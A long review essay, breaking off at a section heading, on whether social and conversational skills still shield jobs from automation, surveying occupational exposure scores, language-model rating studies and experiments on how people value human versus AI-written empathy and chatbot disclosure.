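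Later studies qualify this finding. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, used the same surveys and found that the rising return to social skills went largely to college-educated workers. *Identifying the Multiple Skills in SBTC* (2019) finds that wages rose in jobs that involve leadership, while employment grew in jobs that involve cooperation. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, also report that the share of jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics has risen by more than 50% since 2010, reversing its earlier decline.

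These trends are good evidence that employers valued social skills more as computers spread, but much weaker evidence that machines cannot learn them. In an earlier draft, Deming (2015) relied on Frey and Osborne's bottleneck and on the "continued failure of the Turing test". He gave one partial exception, Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that fooled a third of the judges in 2014 by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English. If social skill became more valuable because computers lacked it, its value could fall once they have it.

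### Objections to the scores

Frey and Osborne admit that their 70 labels are subjective, and the labels came from people who thought that social intelligence was a bottleneck. They reply that they labelled only the jobs they felt surest about, and that their judgements were consistent because the classifier could predict labels it had not seen. But if the labellers had wrongly marked every persuasive job as safe, the classifier would have learned the mistake and still passed this test. The classifier's results sometimes contradicted the labels. Waiters were labelled as not automatable, for example, but the classifier gave them a 0.94 probability of automation. Frey and Osborne describe this feature as a way to correct mislabelled jobs, though the method cannot show which was right about waiters. The results also look more precise than they are. Middle school teachers got 0.17, almost 40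 times the figure for elementary teachers, and there is no obvious technical reason for the gap.

A second objection is that Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations. In 2013 they conceded that their figures miss the many cases where a machine does part of a job and frees the worker for the rest. In their 2023 reassessment, they defended their approach against task-by-task scoring with the example of lamplighters. Electric lights replaced lamplighters without a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts, so a count of automatable tasks would have wrongly shown the job to be safe.

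Deming and colleagues report that US retail sales employment fell by 25% in a decade, probably because of online shopping. Online shops let customers buy without talking to anyone, so they did not need to match a salesperson's charm. This weakens Deming and colleagues' claim about social skills, because a job's need for social skill protects it only while the service is delivered in a way that requires that skill.

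The most serious problem for human-facing jobs is that O*NET measures how much of a skill a job needs, not how hard that skill is for a machine. Frey and Osborne knew that O*NET was a poor fit. They cite earlier attempts to use its ratings to find jobs that could move abroad, which ranked judges among the easiest to move and telephone operators among the hardest. They hoped to solve this by combining the ratings with hand labels, but the ratings still reflect what is difficult for people, and different things are difficult for machines. A program might write a persuasive fundraising letter, which few people can do well, and miss that a caller has started to cry, which almost anyone would notice. Steele (2024) answers a separate objection, to scoring whole jobs, by scoring 41 tasks instead. One of the bottlenecks she uses is "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and feel.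 She tests two assumptions about how severe the bottlenecks are, but her results still depend on those assumptions.

### What the authors have said since language models

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, published ten years after their original paper, Frey and Osborne withdrew much of their claim about conversation. They wrote that AI could take over social tasks that people do remotely, and expected telemarketers, call centre operators and travel agents to "vanish". In 2013 they had given travel agents a 0.099 probability of automation. They also noted that Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with some suppliers, although they had used negotiation as one of their four measures of social intelligence.

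In "Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal," Frey and Osborne still treat social intelligence as a barrier to automation for work done in person and for long relationships. As a rule of thumb, they say, the more transactional a relationship is, the easier it is to automate. Amazon, for example, gives large brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and uses AI for small contracts. They also think firms would not trust a system that makes things up to deal with important customers. In 2013 they had argued that machines could not hold a conversation, but their newer argument is that machines have no body, make mistakes and do not inspire trust. The point about trust is partly a claim about what customers want.

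The argument about mistakes is partly out of date. Frey and Osborne suggested in 2023 that language models might be close to their upper limit, but models have since improved far beyond that. Frey still doubts their reliability in new situations. In the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI's potential for humanity* (2026), he points out that amateurs beat the best Go programs by steering them into positions that had not come up in training.

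Deming now makes the strongest case that social skill itself is still a barrier. In a 2026 episode of his podcast, he accepts that AI already beats people at reading emotions in faces, which Frey and Osborne thought it could not do. He argues that people are still better at learning who a particular person is. A machine gets little clear feedback to learn from in teamwork, much as in the social worker's visits. Knowing one colleague also helps little in understanding the next, so people have to build each relationship separately.

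His experimental evidence is less convincing than his argument about relationships. He cites a study in which GPT-4 did badly at inferring what people wanted from the routes they took, and another in which language models asked for clarification a third as often as people and made follow-up requests a sixteenth as often. Both studies tested models much weaker than today's, and training may be able to make models ask more questions. The argument about relationships does not depend on those results, but it applies only to jobs in which the worker knows the person, which excludes a call centre agent who will never speak to the same customer again.

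## The case that language models have removed the barrier

Frey and Osborne now accept that machines can handle much remote interpersonal work, and Deming defends the value of social skill mainly where people know each other. Others think language models have removed the technical barrier almost entirely. They argue that the old suitability rubric marked conversation down mostly because of doubts about supervised learning, which needs labelled examples of each task. Modern chatbots do not learn their tasks that way.

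### What became of the old objections

A supervised system for a clinic's phone line needed thousands of recorded calls, but a language model does not need a separate dataset for each task. Its developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, using the word that actually comes next as the right answer, and then adjust it using people's judgements of its replies. Eloundou and colleagues point out that one such model can translate, classify and write code, tasks that each used to require a specialised model built by expert engineers on data from that field.

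Language models still need feedback, though. People who judge a model's replies during training mostly judge the text. They can see whether a reply to a grieving caller is kind and clear, but not whether the caller felt better a week later. A bereavement helpline has no equivalent of a shop's sales record, so the 2017 criterion about clear feedback still counts against automating its work.

Of the objections to automating conversational work, the one about unstructured conversation has weakened most. A language model does not need an example of every turn a call might take, because it handles each turn the same way, by taking in everything said so far and producing the next reply. If a caller wants to move an appointment, mentions a pain in her chest and asks about a prescription, the model just has a longer input. The limit is how much text the model can take in. In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues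 told their raters to assume a limit of 2,000 words. At 150 words a minute, that is about 13 minutes of talk, enough for a call about a bill but not for an hour with a social worker. Some current models can take in hundreds of thousands of words, so the limit no longer rules out any ordinary conversation.

Language models also learned much of the common sense and background knowledge that computers lacked in 2017 from text, so long chains of reasoning are less of an obstacle. The 2026 systems that Mouchel and colleagues describe make plans with many steps, browse the web, fill in forms and manage email and calendars. They can easily work out that the chest pain matters more than the appointment. Planning over months is still hard, because feedback on work like the social worker's still comes late.

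Supervised systems had trouble keeping up with a changing world, and the 2023 model had a similar weakness. Raters were told that it knew nothing from the past year unless the input contained it. That exception solves most of the problem for a call centre, because a firm can add its new refund policy to the input and the model will use it without retraining. Looking up recent facts on the internet counted as extra software in 2023, but by 2026 Mouchel and colleagues treated it as a built-in ability. Changes that nobody writes down are still a difficulty, such as a doctor running late all week, which a good receptionist would know about.

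Two criteria have changed less. Language models still make mistakes, so automation still depends on whether people can tolerate errors, and a wrong delivery date is easier to tolerate than a wrong dose of medicine. A chatbot also has no body, which matters a great deal in nursing but not on a telephone helpline.

### A clear explanation and a true one

Language models are good at explaining things to people, but the rubric's statement about explanation concerned a system's ability to give a true account of how it reached its own answer.

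A bank that uses a language model to decide on loans can prompt it to explain a refusal. The model may generate a clear paragraph stating that the applicant's income is too low for the repayments. But it generates that paragraph the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in the process guarantees that income was the deciding factor. The neural networks of 2017 often produced no explanation at all. A fluent but false explanation may be worse than none for a customer who wants to appeal, because she will spend her effort on the wrong point.

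Studies of exposure illustrate the gap because many ask models to justify their ratings. Mouchel and colleagues had another model score such justifications for faithfulness, and the average was 3.98 out of 5. This score measures whether the documents given to the model support its reasoning, not whether the reasoning produced the rating. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, coded 18,583 justifications that nine models wrote for their ratings of British work. Ratings were lower where the justification mentioned human constraints or explicit limitations, but a model that settled on a rating first and then wrote a matching reason would produce the same pattern.

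There is also some evidence that the reasons a model gives don't fully explain its labels. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. When the model had no supporting documents, more than 20% of the labels changed, so a confident justification of either label would omit the role of chance.

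How much it matters whether an explanation reflects the actual reasoning behind it depends on the job. A tutor's explanation of fractions is right or wrong regardless of how the tutor arrived at it, but an official who turns down a benefits claim owes the claimant the actual grounds. The old objection therefore still holds for decisions that people can challenge, but mostly no longer applies to work that consists of explaining.

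### How the 2023 rubric classes a task

Eloundou and colleagues dropped the questions about learning and asked whether a language model would at least halve the time a task takes. Raters imagined a worker of average skill using the model and put each task in one of four classes.

| Class | When a task belongs in it | An example from the rubric | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model does not halve the time, or quality falls | In-person demonstrations | 0 |
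| E1, direct exposure | The model alone halves the time | Answering questions about a document | 1 |
| E2, exposure through software | Software built on the model could halve the time | Suggesting live replies to customer service agents | ½ |
| E3, exposure through images | The model needs to read or create images | Reading text from PDFs | ½ |

The researchers merged E3 into E2 for their analysis and combined the classes in three ways:

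α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Here E1 and E2 are the shares of an occupation's tasks in each class. Based on human ratings, the average occupation scored 0.14 on α, 0.30 on β and 0.46 on ζ. More than two thirds of the ζ score therefore depends on additional software or image tools.

People and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks about whether a model alone would be enough (α). That figure overstates how closely their ratings matched, because both put only about 15% of tasks in that class, and two raters who picked that many tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their answers was 0.22. Both rated most tasks as not directly exposed, but they agreed much less about which ones were.

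The test's definition of equal quality particularly affects interpersonal work. Quality is equal if the person who receives the result would not notice, or would not care, that a model had helped. A widow might care very much that a machine wrote the undertaker's letter, and the letter would then fail the test however good it was. So this rubric, like its predecessor, includes human preference in what looks like a technical score.

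The test is also worded for a worker using a tool. A therapist with a chatbot beside her still spends fifty minutes in a fifty-minute session, so the tool saves her no time. If the chatbot held the session instead, it would save her all fifty minutes. The dispute about conversational jobs is largely about this second case, which the wording fits much less well.

### Low scores by instruction

The full instructions to raters put a task that "requires a high degree of human interaction" in class E0, with in-person demonstrations as an example. A rater who followed this rule would score such a task 0 without considering what a language model could do with it.

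Suppose a benefits adviser has five equally important tasks. Two are writing up notes and drafting letters, which score 1 each. The other three are interviewing claimants, explaining the rules and negotiating with a landlord. If the rule puts all three in E0, they score 0 and the job scores 0.40. If raters ignored the rule and thought that extra software would halve the time these tasks take, the job would score 0.70, and if they thought a chatbot alone was enough, it would score 1.00. The difference comes entirely from how raters treat the conversations. The 0.40 is therefore not evidence that language models are bad at advising people, because it results from the instruction raters were given.

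The rule probably had less effect than its wording suggests. Its example is about being physically present, and Eloundou and colleagues did not apply it to all dealings with people. One of their worked examples rates "Negotiate purchases or contracts" E2 because each side could write down its view and a model could help resolve the dispute. Raters must have had to decide for themselves what counted as a "high degree" of interaction. Most of them also did not know which occupation an activity came from, so they could not tell whether "advise" meant advising by chat or at a hospital bedside. It is hard to say how many of the interpersonal tasks that scored 0 did so because of the rule.

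The rule rarely comes up when people use the scores. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, write that the 2023 figures have become central to the debate about the future of work, and that people who use them do not always mention the limitations their authors named. Later rubrics have similar rules. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, reproduce one whose lowest class, "no automation", typically holds tasks that are highly physical, "deeply emotional" or restricted by law. That wording would keep a counsellor's score low even if a model counselled perfectly.

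### Measures that put talkers near the top

Other measures have no such rule, and some rank jobs that involve a lot of talking very high. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2023) based their measure on abilities instead of tasks. O*NET rates how much each occupation relies on abilities such as understanding speech and speaking clearly, and crowd workers had judged how closely each ability relates to uses of AI, including language modelling. An occupation scores highly if it relies on the abilities most closely related to language modelling. Telemarketers came first, followed by university teachers of subjects such as English and history.

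Telemarketers also topped Frey and Osborne's 2013 list, but because the job needed little social intelligence. They top the 2023 ranking because the job consists of language. The change matters more for teachers and advisers, whose dependence on dealing with people made them safe under the 2013 method. The 2023 method rates them as highly exposed because their work involves so much talking. Neither list was based on trying out a machine on the job. An overlap in abilities also cannot establish whether a model would help telemarketers or replace them, or whether people would be willing to talk to it.

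Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025) is based on how people use a chatbot. As Wang, Wei and Wang summarise the method in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), the Microsoft researchers took anonymised conversations with Bing Copilot, matched both the user's goal and the chatbot's action to O*NET work activities, and combined the results into a score for each occupation. The goal and the action are often different activities. If someone asks how to appeal against a parking fine, the user is preparing an appeal and the chatbot is advising a member of the public. Users mostly wanted help with finding information and writing, while the chatbot was mostly giving information, writing, teaching and advising. Interpreters, sales representatives and customer service staff were among the highest-scoring occupations.

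Copilot usage data is better evidence for the optimists' case than any rubric, because it records what happened rather than what a rater imagined. Much chatbot use already consists of informing, explaining and advising. But people who ask Copilot a question have chosen to ask a machine, and they may differ a lot from people who ring their bank. O*NET also puts advice in a chat window and advice in a consulting room under the same broad activity. A high score shows that the activities overlap, but not whether the chatbot's advice could replace the worker's.

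Scores for service industries changed even more. Wang and colleagues used language models to score the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements from 2021 to 2025. Exposure was highest in finance, professional services and information, and lowest in accommodation and food services, retail, and transport and warehousing. The Hoover Institution essay had reported that these three lowest-scoring industries were more exposed than education and health care under the older rubric. The scores changed because they measured different things, not because workers such as waiters had become harder to replace. The older scores reflected whether a system could learn the work from data, while the newer ones reflected whether generative AI would save much of the time the work takes, which it seldom does for waiting tables.

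### Rescoring for AI agents

The 2023 scores are for a chatbot that could not browse the web. In November 2026 Mouchel and colleagues published new scores for an agent, a system that can plan, use websites and work in ordinary office software with the worker's permission. Seven models rated all 18,796 pairings of task and occupation in O*NET. Before rating a task, each model received up to five passages from news reports and research abstracts, along with the six facts about the occupation that O*NET collects from workers. The model then split the task into two to five steps and labeled the task according to the step that takes most of the time.

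A more capable system might be expected to raise scores everywhere. It did so for work with documents. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. Work that happens live, with other people, mostly went the other way:

- Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05.
- Explaining a blood test to a patient moved from E1 to E0, as did announcing a flight delay.
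- Advising a chiropractor's patients, negotiating bargaining agreements and presenting a case to a jury moved from E2 to E0.

The 2026 rubric also puts a task in E0 if more than half of the work depends on in-person interaction that text or browser actions cannot replace, and it includes live work such as speeches and giving instructions. These falls should therefore not be read as a finding that agents cannot talk to people. In one published example, the task was a neuropsychologist's work in educating and counselling families. The model found the news passages irrelevant because they were about careers advice, so it had no outside evidence for its label, but it still chose E0 on the grounds that the work needs physical presence and live interaction.

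The new scores also miss some use that is already happening. Of 1,288 tasks for which people demonstrably use Claude, the version of the index adjusted to Claude usage puts 304 in the E0 range, including recommending products to customers, delivering chemistry lectures, and interviewing people and recording their answers. Mouchel and colleagues reasonably reply that people can use a model for part of a task without halving the time it takes. A statistical assistant may get help writing the questions and still have to conduct the interviews. They advise reading a low score to mean that AI offers no way to halve the time, not that it is useless. That reading still assumes that the statistical assistant, rather than a model, conducts the interviews.

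The same seven models gave the average task a score of 0.465 without passages, facts about the occupation or a step-by-step method, and 0.311 with all three. Because the study added all three at once, it isn't clear which of them lowered the scores, or how much of the drop came from the question about face-to-face discussions, the part that would matter most for interpersonal work. The raters were also fairly small models judging what larger ones can do, which may have made their ratings conservative.

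Giving models documents to work from makes their labels more stable. In their earlier paper, Mouchel and colleagues found that changing the temperature altered fewer than 1.6% of labels once the models had documents, and that human and machine judges preferred the new labels in over 72% of disagreements. In November the group declined to count similar comparisons as evidence because it had picked cases that favoured its own labels. Stable labels can also be inaccurate, since a model that reliably follows an instruction to score live conversation at 0 will give very stable labels even if that score is wrong.

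### A worker played by a model

Wan and colleagues tried to avoid relying on a fixed list of what AI can do. They had a language model play a worker in an interview with a labour economist. The model made up an employer and a number of years' experience. It then listed the steps of the task with the minutes each takes, looked at a sample request and a chatbot's answer, and estimated how many minutes the chatbot would save on each step. The researchers ran the interview three times for each task and took the median time saving. They called a task moderately exposed if the saving was at least 25% and highly exposed if it was at least 50%.

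On this measure, 46.6% of occupations have at least half of their tasks at moderate or high exposure. The figure is 68.7% under the rubric with the "deeply emotional" class, which the researchers ran for comparison. Thinking through the steps of a task seems to reveal obstacles that a quick judgement misses. The most common obstacle was physical contact, and live interaction, real-time monitoring, privacy and access to company systems also accounted for many low scores.

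The record of steps is most useful for interpersonal tasks, because it shows why a score is low. For example, restaurant hosts take and record reservations, which is a short, repetitive conversation. The rubric put the saving at 80% to 100%, but the simulation put it at 0% to 25%, partly because a chatbot with no link to the restaurant's waiting list cannot update it or call people back when a table comes free. This problem has nothing to do with conversation, and a restaurant could solve it by buying software. An E0 label alone would not distinguish this task from comforting a dying patient.

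In one worked example, the model estimated that a chatbot would save a computer programmer 10 minutes of a 30-minute talk with a product manager, but 25 of the 45 minutes spent drafting the core of a program. Across occupations, though, exposure rises with the importance of speaking. The correlation between the importance of speaking and the share of tasks with at least moderate exposure was 0.66, against 0.75 for writing. This is partly because jobs that need a lot of speaking tend to be office jobs that also need a lot of writing. Still, it is evidence against the idea that talking protects a job from having any of its tasks exposed.

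The measure relies on imagined workers, not timings of real ones. It covers chatbots but not agents, so it will understate what current systems can do where the obstacle is access to software. Wan and colleagues also compared ten models directly on work requests. The models differed most on activities that involve instructing or advising, and least on checking and record-keeping. The largest difference was on "Provide technical guidance to other personnel". If better models outperform weaker ones mainly on advice, scores for advisory work will go out of date sooner than scores for record-keeping. The ten models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are already well behind the best available.

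### What changes when the rater changes

Most of these scores come from language models, so it matters which model does the scoring. Henseke and colleagues gave nine models from three companies the same instructions and the same 1,100 combinations of work activity and occupation group. The activities included selling, persuading, and counselling or caring for people. They weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each activity was in their jobs. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on the model.

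The ranking of jobs was much steadier. Correlations between the models' rankings ran from 0.74 to 0.92. Raising the time-saving threshold from a quarter to a half cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29% to 4% but hardly changed the ranking. Small changes to the prompt mattered more than repeating the same prompt. Switching between versions of Google's models changed the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model. It is therefore safer to claim that one kind of job is more exposed than another than to claim that some percentage of human-facing jobs is highly exposed, which means very little without the rater and the threshold.

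Even the rankings have a weakness, and it is a serious one for interpersonal work. Henseke and colleagues describe each rating as a sum:

rating = true exposure + error shared by all raters + error particular to one rater + chance

Averaging nine models reduces the last two terms but not the shared error, which the data cannot separate from true exposure. According to the paper, the models' training text probably includes the academic and policy writing that defined AI exposure. That writing includes decades of confident statements that machines lack empathy and cannot persuade. If the models absorbed that view, all nine would rate counselling's exposure too low, and their agreement would look like evidence for the low rating.

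In the British ranking, sales and customer service jobs fall into the two lowest of four skill groups, whose workers average the 29th and 14th percentiles of exposure. Those groups also include manual jobs, which pull the averages down. Even so, the ranking differs greatly from the Copilot records, which put customer service staff near the top. The Copilot score is high when a chatbot already does the same kind of activity for somebody, while the British score is high when an assistant would save the worker time. Both scores give only indirect evidence of whether a machine could take customer calls on its own.

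## The case that people will go on wanting a person

Many people expect much conversational work, such as handling customer calls, to stay with people even if machines could do it as well as a good worker, because customers, patients and pupils will ask for a person or the law will require one. Exposure scores cannot settle whether they are right, since that depends on demand and responsibility. The expectation also rests on several arguments, which lead to different predictions about what will happen as machines get better at conversation.

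### Why someone might insist on a person

Sometimes the person is part of what the customer buys. A couple who hire a wedding celebrant want somebody to stand up and marry them, and a recording of a better speech would not be a substitute. In jobs like this, more eloquent machines should not reduce the demand for people.

Attention can also be valuable because the giver has given something up to provide it. A widow knows that a neighbour who sits with her for an afternoon has given up that time, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing, however good its replies are. Better chatbots might even make human attention more valuable, because once anyone can get a perfect letter of condolence for free, a clumsy handwritten one may mean more.

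Trust is different because experience can change it. Someone who doubts that a machine will understand her pension question may stop doubting after a few good answers. If distrust of machines keeps people in these jobs, it should protect them less as machines improve and customers get used to them. Better conversation would not remove the suspicion that the machine serves the company rather than the customer, though customers can suspect the same of a salesman on commission.

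People also want someone to answer for a mistake. A patient can report a pharmacist to a regulator, and the pharmacist can lose her licence. This argument holds however well machines converse, but it protects fewer jobs than it seems to, because one person can take responsibility for many conversations she did not hold. A company can also answer for its machine. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

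Finally, a law or a profession's rules may require a person. Such a rule protects the job however well a machine talks, but that protection can disappear quickly if the rule changes.

### Paying for the human part

The economist Alex Imas has worked out the first argument in most detail, in *What will be scarce?* (2026). He expects AI to make standardised goods and services cheap, leaving people with more money to spend. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their income on things whose value depends on who provides them. He calls this the "relational sector", which includes teachers, nurses, therapists and hotel staff. His precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now, although Americans eat more than they did then.

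Imas's experimental evidence comes from a study in which he and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21% to the value of one made by AI. Imas concludes that AI involvement makes an object feel reproducible, however few copies exist. The reasoning extends naturally to therapists, since a therapist cannot give the same hour to two clients, but the experiment did not test this.

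In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* (2026), Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, points to jobs that have survived technology that can do some or all of the work. Hotels still hire pianists more than a century after the invention of the player piano. Restaurants have had tablets that take orders and payments since 2013, yet the US still has 1.9 million waiters, and official forecasters expect the number to fall by only 1% over the next decade.

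These examples are good evidence that some demand survives automation, but not that most of it does. A reader of Ozimek's essay replied that since 1900 the US population has grown more than four and a half times and the number of musicians only two and a half times, leaving about half as many musicians per head. Ozimek concedes that sound films put cinema musicians out of work. Replying to Imas, the economist Philip Trammell raised a more general objection. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer, yet performers receive almost none of total spending. Trammell thinks this is mostly because inventors kept creating other things to buy. If AI speeds up invention, extra income could again go to new products rather than to people.

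The most direct test with real money found no premium for human work. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) ran a market in computer games with 1,025 Americans. Some games came from participants working with an AI coding agent, and others came from an AI that chose the design itself. Buyers stated the most they would pay to play a game, up to a dollar, and the experimenters held them to it. Buyers who did not know who had designed the games offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and those who did know offered 6.0 cents more. The two figures are statistically indistinguishable. Knowing that the human designer would receive the money made no difference either.

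But these buyers never met the designers, and Conlon and Schwardmann say that customers who know a particular producer might show a preference that a label does not bring out. Their result is therefore more relevant to a single call to a bank than to years of seeing the same therapist.

### The EPOCH framework

Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon, of MIT's Sloan School of Management, approach the question by listing what people bring to work. Their framework, EPOCH, has five groups of capabilities, which MIT Sloan (2025) lists as:

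- empathy and emotional intelligence
- presence, networking and connectedness
- opinion, judgement and ethics
- creativity and imagination
- hope, vision and leadership

Loaiza and Rigobon rate O*NET tasks on these capabilities and produce two further scores, one for the risk that a machine replaces the worker and one for how much it could help. Clinical psychologists, childcare providers and emergency management directors often need high levels of EPOCH capabilities. Loaiza and Rigobon report that human-intensive tasks became more numerous between 2016 and 2024, and that workers did them more often. The tasks O*NET added in 2024 also scored higher than those that disappeared that year.

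Much of the framework is about what people can do better than machines, although it is often read as a list of things people will always want from other people. Loaiza and Rigobon started from situations in which statistical models do badly, such as small or biased datasets, cases far from the training data and moral dilemmas, and asked how people cope with them. If machines improve at these, the framework gives no reason to expect the work to stay human. Empathy is at least partly an exception. MIT Sloan says that AI may detect an emotion, but a person can share it. That claim is about who the words come from, so it would hold even if a machine's words were better. Rigobon's 2026 slides, which MIT Sloan (2026) hosts, add that the capabilities are human but "not necessarily universally good".

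The trend from 2016 to 2024 is weak evidence about language models, because they were not widely used for most of those years. O*NET's stricter relevance threshold also took effect in 2024, so some tasks may have disappeared from its database that year because of the new rule rather than because workers stopped doing them.

### Changing only the name on the reply

Psychologists can test more cleanly whether the source of a reply matters by keeping its words the same and changing only who the reader thinks wrote it. The largest set of these experiments is in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Across nine studies, 6,282 participants described an emotional situation of their own and received an AI-written reply labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. They rated the reply as more empathic and supportive, and felt better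 after reading it, when they thought a person had written it.

This difference persisted across several language models and across short and long replies. It came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. People also rated a "human" reply lower when they suspected that AI had helped write it. Both results fit the argument that people value attention because it takes someone's time and effort. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports another finding that fits, that participants would wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot's was available at once.

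A better reply can more than make up for an unpopular label, though. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, used 65 medical questions from an online forum, each with one answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each of their 1,454 participants read one question and one answer, and imagined being the patient. The researchers varied both who had written the answer and who the participant thought had written it. The average empathy ratings, out of 5, were:

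| Who wrote the answer | Participants told "physician" | Participants told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Believing that a physician had written the answer added 0.25 to 0.35 points, while having ChatGPT write it added about one point. When people are told the truth about who wrote the answer, the chatbot still scores higher, at 3.30 to the physician's 2.58. Two things weaken the result. The physicians were answering strangers on a public forum, and independent coders thought they sounded far more rushed than the chatbot. The researchers also dropped about 40% of their recruits, mostly through checks on attention and on whether participants remembered the label. Twice as many people remained in the "physician" groups as in the "chatbot" groups, so the effect of the label is uncertain.

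Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found an even smaller penalty for the AI label. Participants rated relationship advice, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, labelling the advice as human or AI had no significant effect on any measure. In the second, with 500, every page repeated the label, and advice labelled as AI-written scored 3.60 for quality, against 3.91 for advice labelled as human. Participants also thought the AI-labelled advice showed less shared emotion, but the label did not significantly change how much they thought the author understood the person or wanted to help.

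The first experiment is weaker evidence against a penalty than it looks. The AI label had the lowest average in all eight comparisons, and the researchers used a strict threshold for significance. The participants also judged advice for an imaginary friend, whereas Rubin and colleagues had people read replies about their own lives. The source would plausibly matter more to someone who is actually upset.

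### Choosing a person and preferring the machine's reply

People can rate an AI's comforting replies higher and still choose a person's. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine a painful event, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. Participants then picked a reply from one of two accurately labelled decks, "human" or "AI". They chose the human deck 57% of the time in the first study, 58% in the second and 62% in the third, yet gave the AI's replies higher ratings.

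In the second study, the AI's replies scored about 0.8 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale than replies written by undergraduate research assistants. When the researchers switched to carefully selected human replies, some by trained crisis responders, the gap fell to about 0.2 points. The comparison therefore gives skilled counsellors much less reason to worry than it gives untrained volunteers.

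The same experiments give mixed support to the argument that people value attention because giving it is a sacrifice. Participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the people had, which is odd if that argument is right. But perceived effort was more strongly linked to empathy when the reply came from a person. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with one extra point of empathy for a human reply and 0.59 points for an AI one.

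The 57% preference for the human reply is real but modest, and participants did not have to pay more or wait longer to get that reply, as most people do for a human therapist. Rubin and colleagues found that people were willing to wait for a human reply, which suggests that some would give something up to get one, at least when they want emotional support. Preferences may be quite different in other kinds of conversation. In a large recruitment trial, most applicants chose an AI interviewer over a human one.

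### Whether the penalty wears off

The most cited evidence of a large penalty for disclosing a chatbot predates modern language models. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive highly structured sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling them at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt and thought the same chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

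The effect was smaller among customers with previous experience of AI, and also when disclosure came later in the call. The first finding suggests that the effect should shrink as more people use chatbots. Delaying disclosure is of limited use, because customers may feel deceived and some laws now prohibit it.

A more recent field experiment found a much smaller loss. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, tested a voice chatbot that offered loads to 11,000 Chinese truck drivers. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot cut the drivers' response rate by about 11%, and giving it filler words and interjections offset part of the loss. The earlier experiment measured purchases of a financial product, while this one measured replies to offers of work, and a driver who needs a load has less reason to care who is offering it. The difference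 between the two results therefore doesn't show that the penalty has fallen from 80% to 11%.

Sounding human does not always help a machine. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) tests an AI service representative that chats about the flu season before turning to the customer's request. The small talk backfired because customers didn't expect it from a machine and found it awkward. Filler words make a machine easier to talk to, but small talk implies an interest in customers that they know it doesn't have.

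In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. This doesn't show that the penalty has vanished, because 98% to 99% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they were talking to an AI. The experiment does show that people will let something they know to be a machine change their minds. In a third group, participants also read the chatbot's instructions to persuade them, and the shift fell to 6.3 points. Participants were less persuaded when they knew the chatbot's purpose, as they might be with a human campaigner.

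According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), earlier experiments found that distrust of AI writing appears when readers think they are seeing a mix of AI and human texts. If so, the penalty could be worst during the changeover, while callers still wonder whether they have reached a person or an AI. Festor and colleagues suggest that people may have got used to AI writing, but part of the penalty returned in their second experiment, when they made the label harder to miss.

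Better writing does not seem to remove the penalty. In Ruben and colleagues' study, the AI label lowered ratings of the chatbot's good answers about as much as ratings of the physicians' weaker ones. Quality can still outweigh the penalty, which is enough for a firm deciding whether to use a machine. None of these experiments followed the same people for years, so the evidence on how familiarity affects the penalty comes from comparing people who have used AI more with people who have used it less. Those groups probably differ in other ways.

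### What people tell surveys

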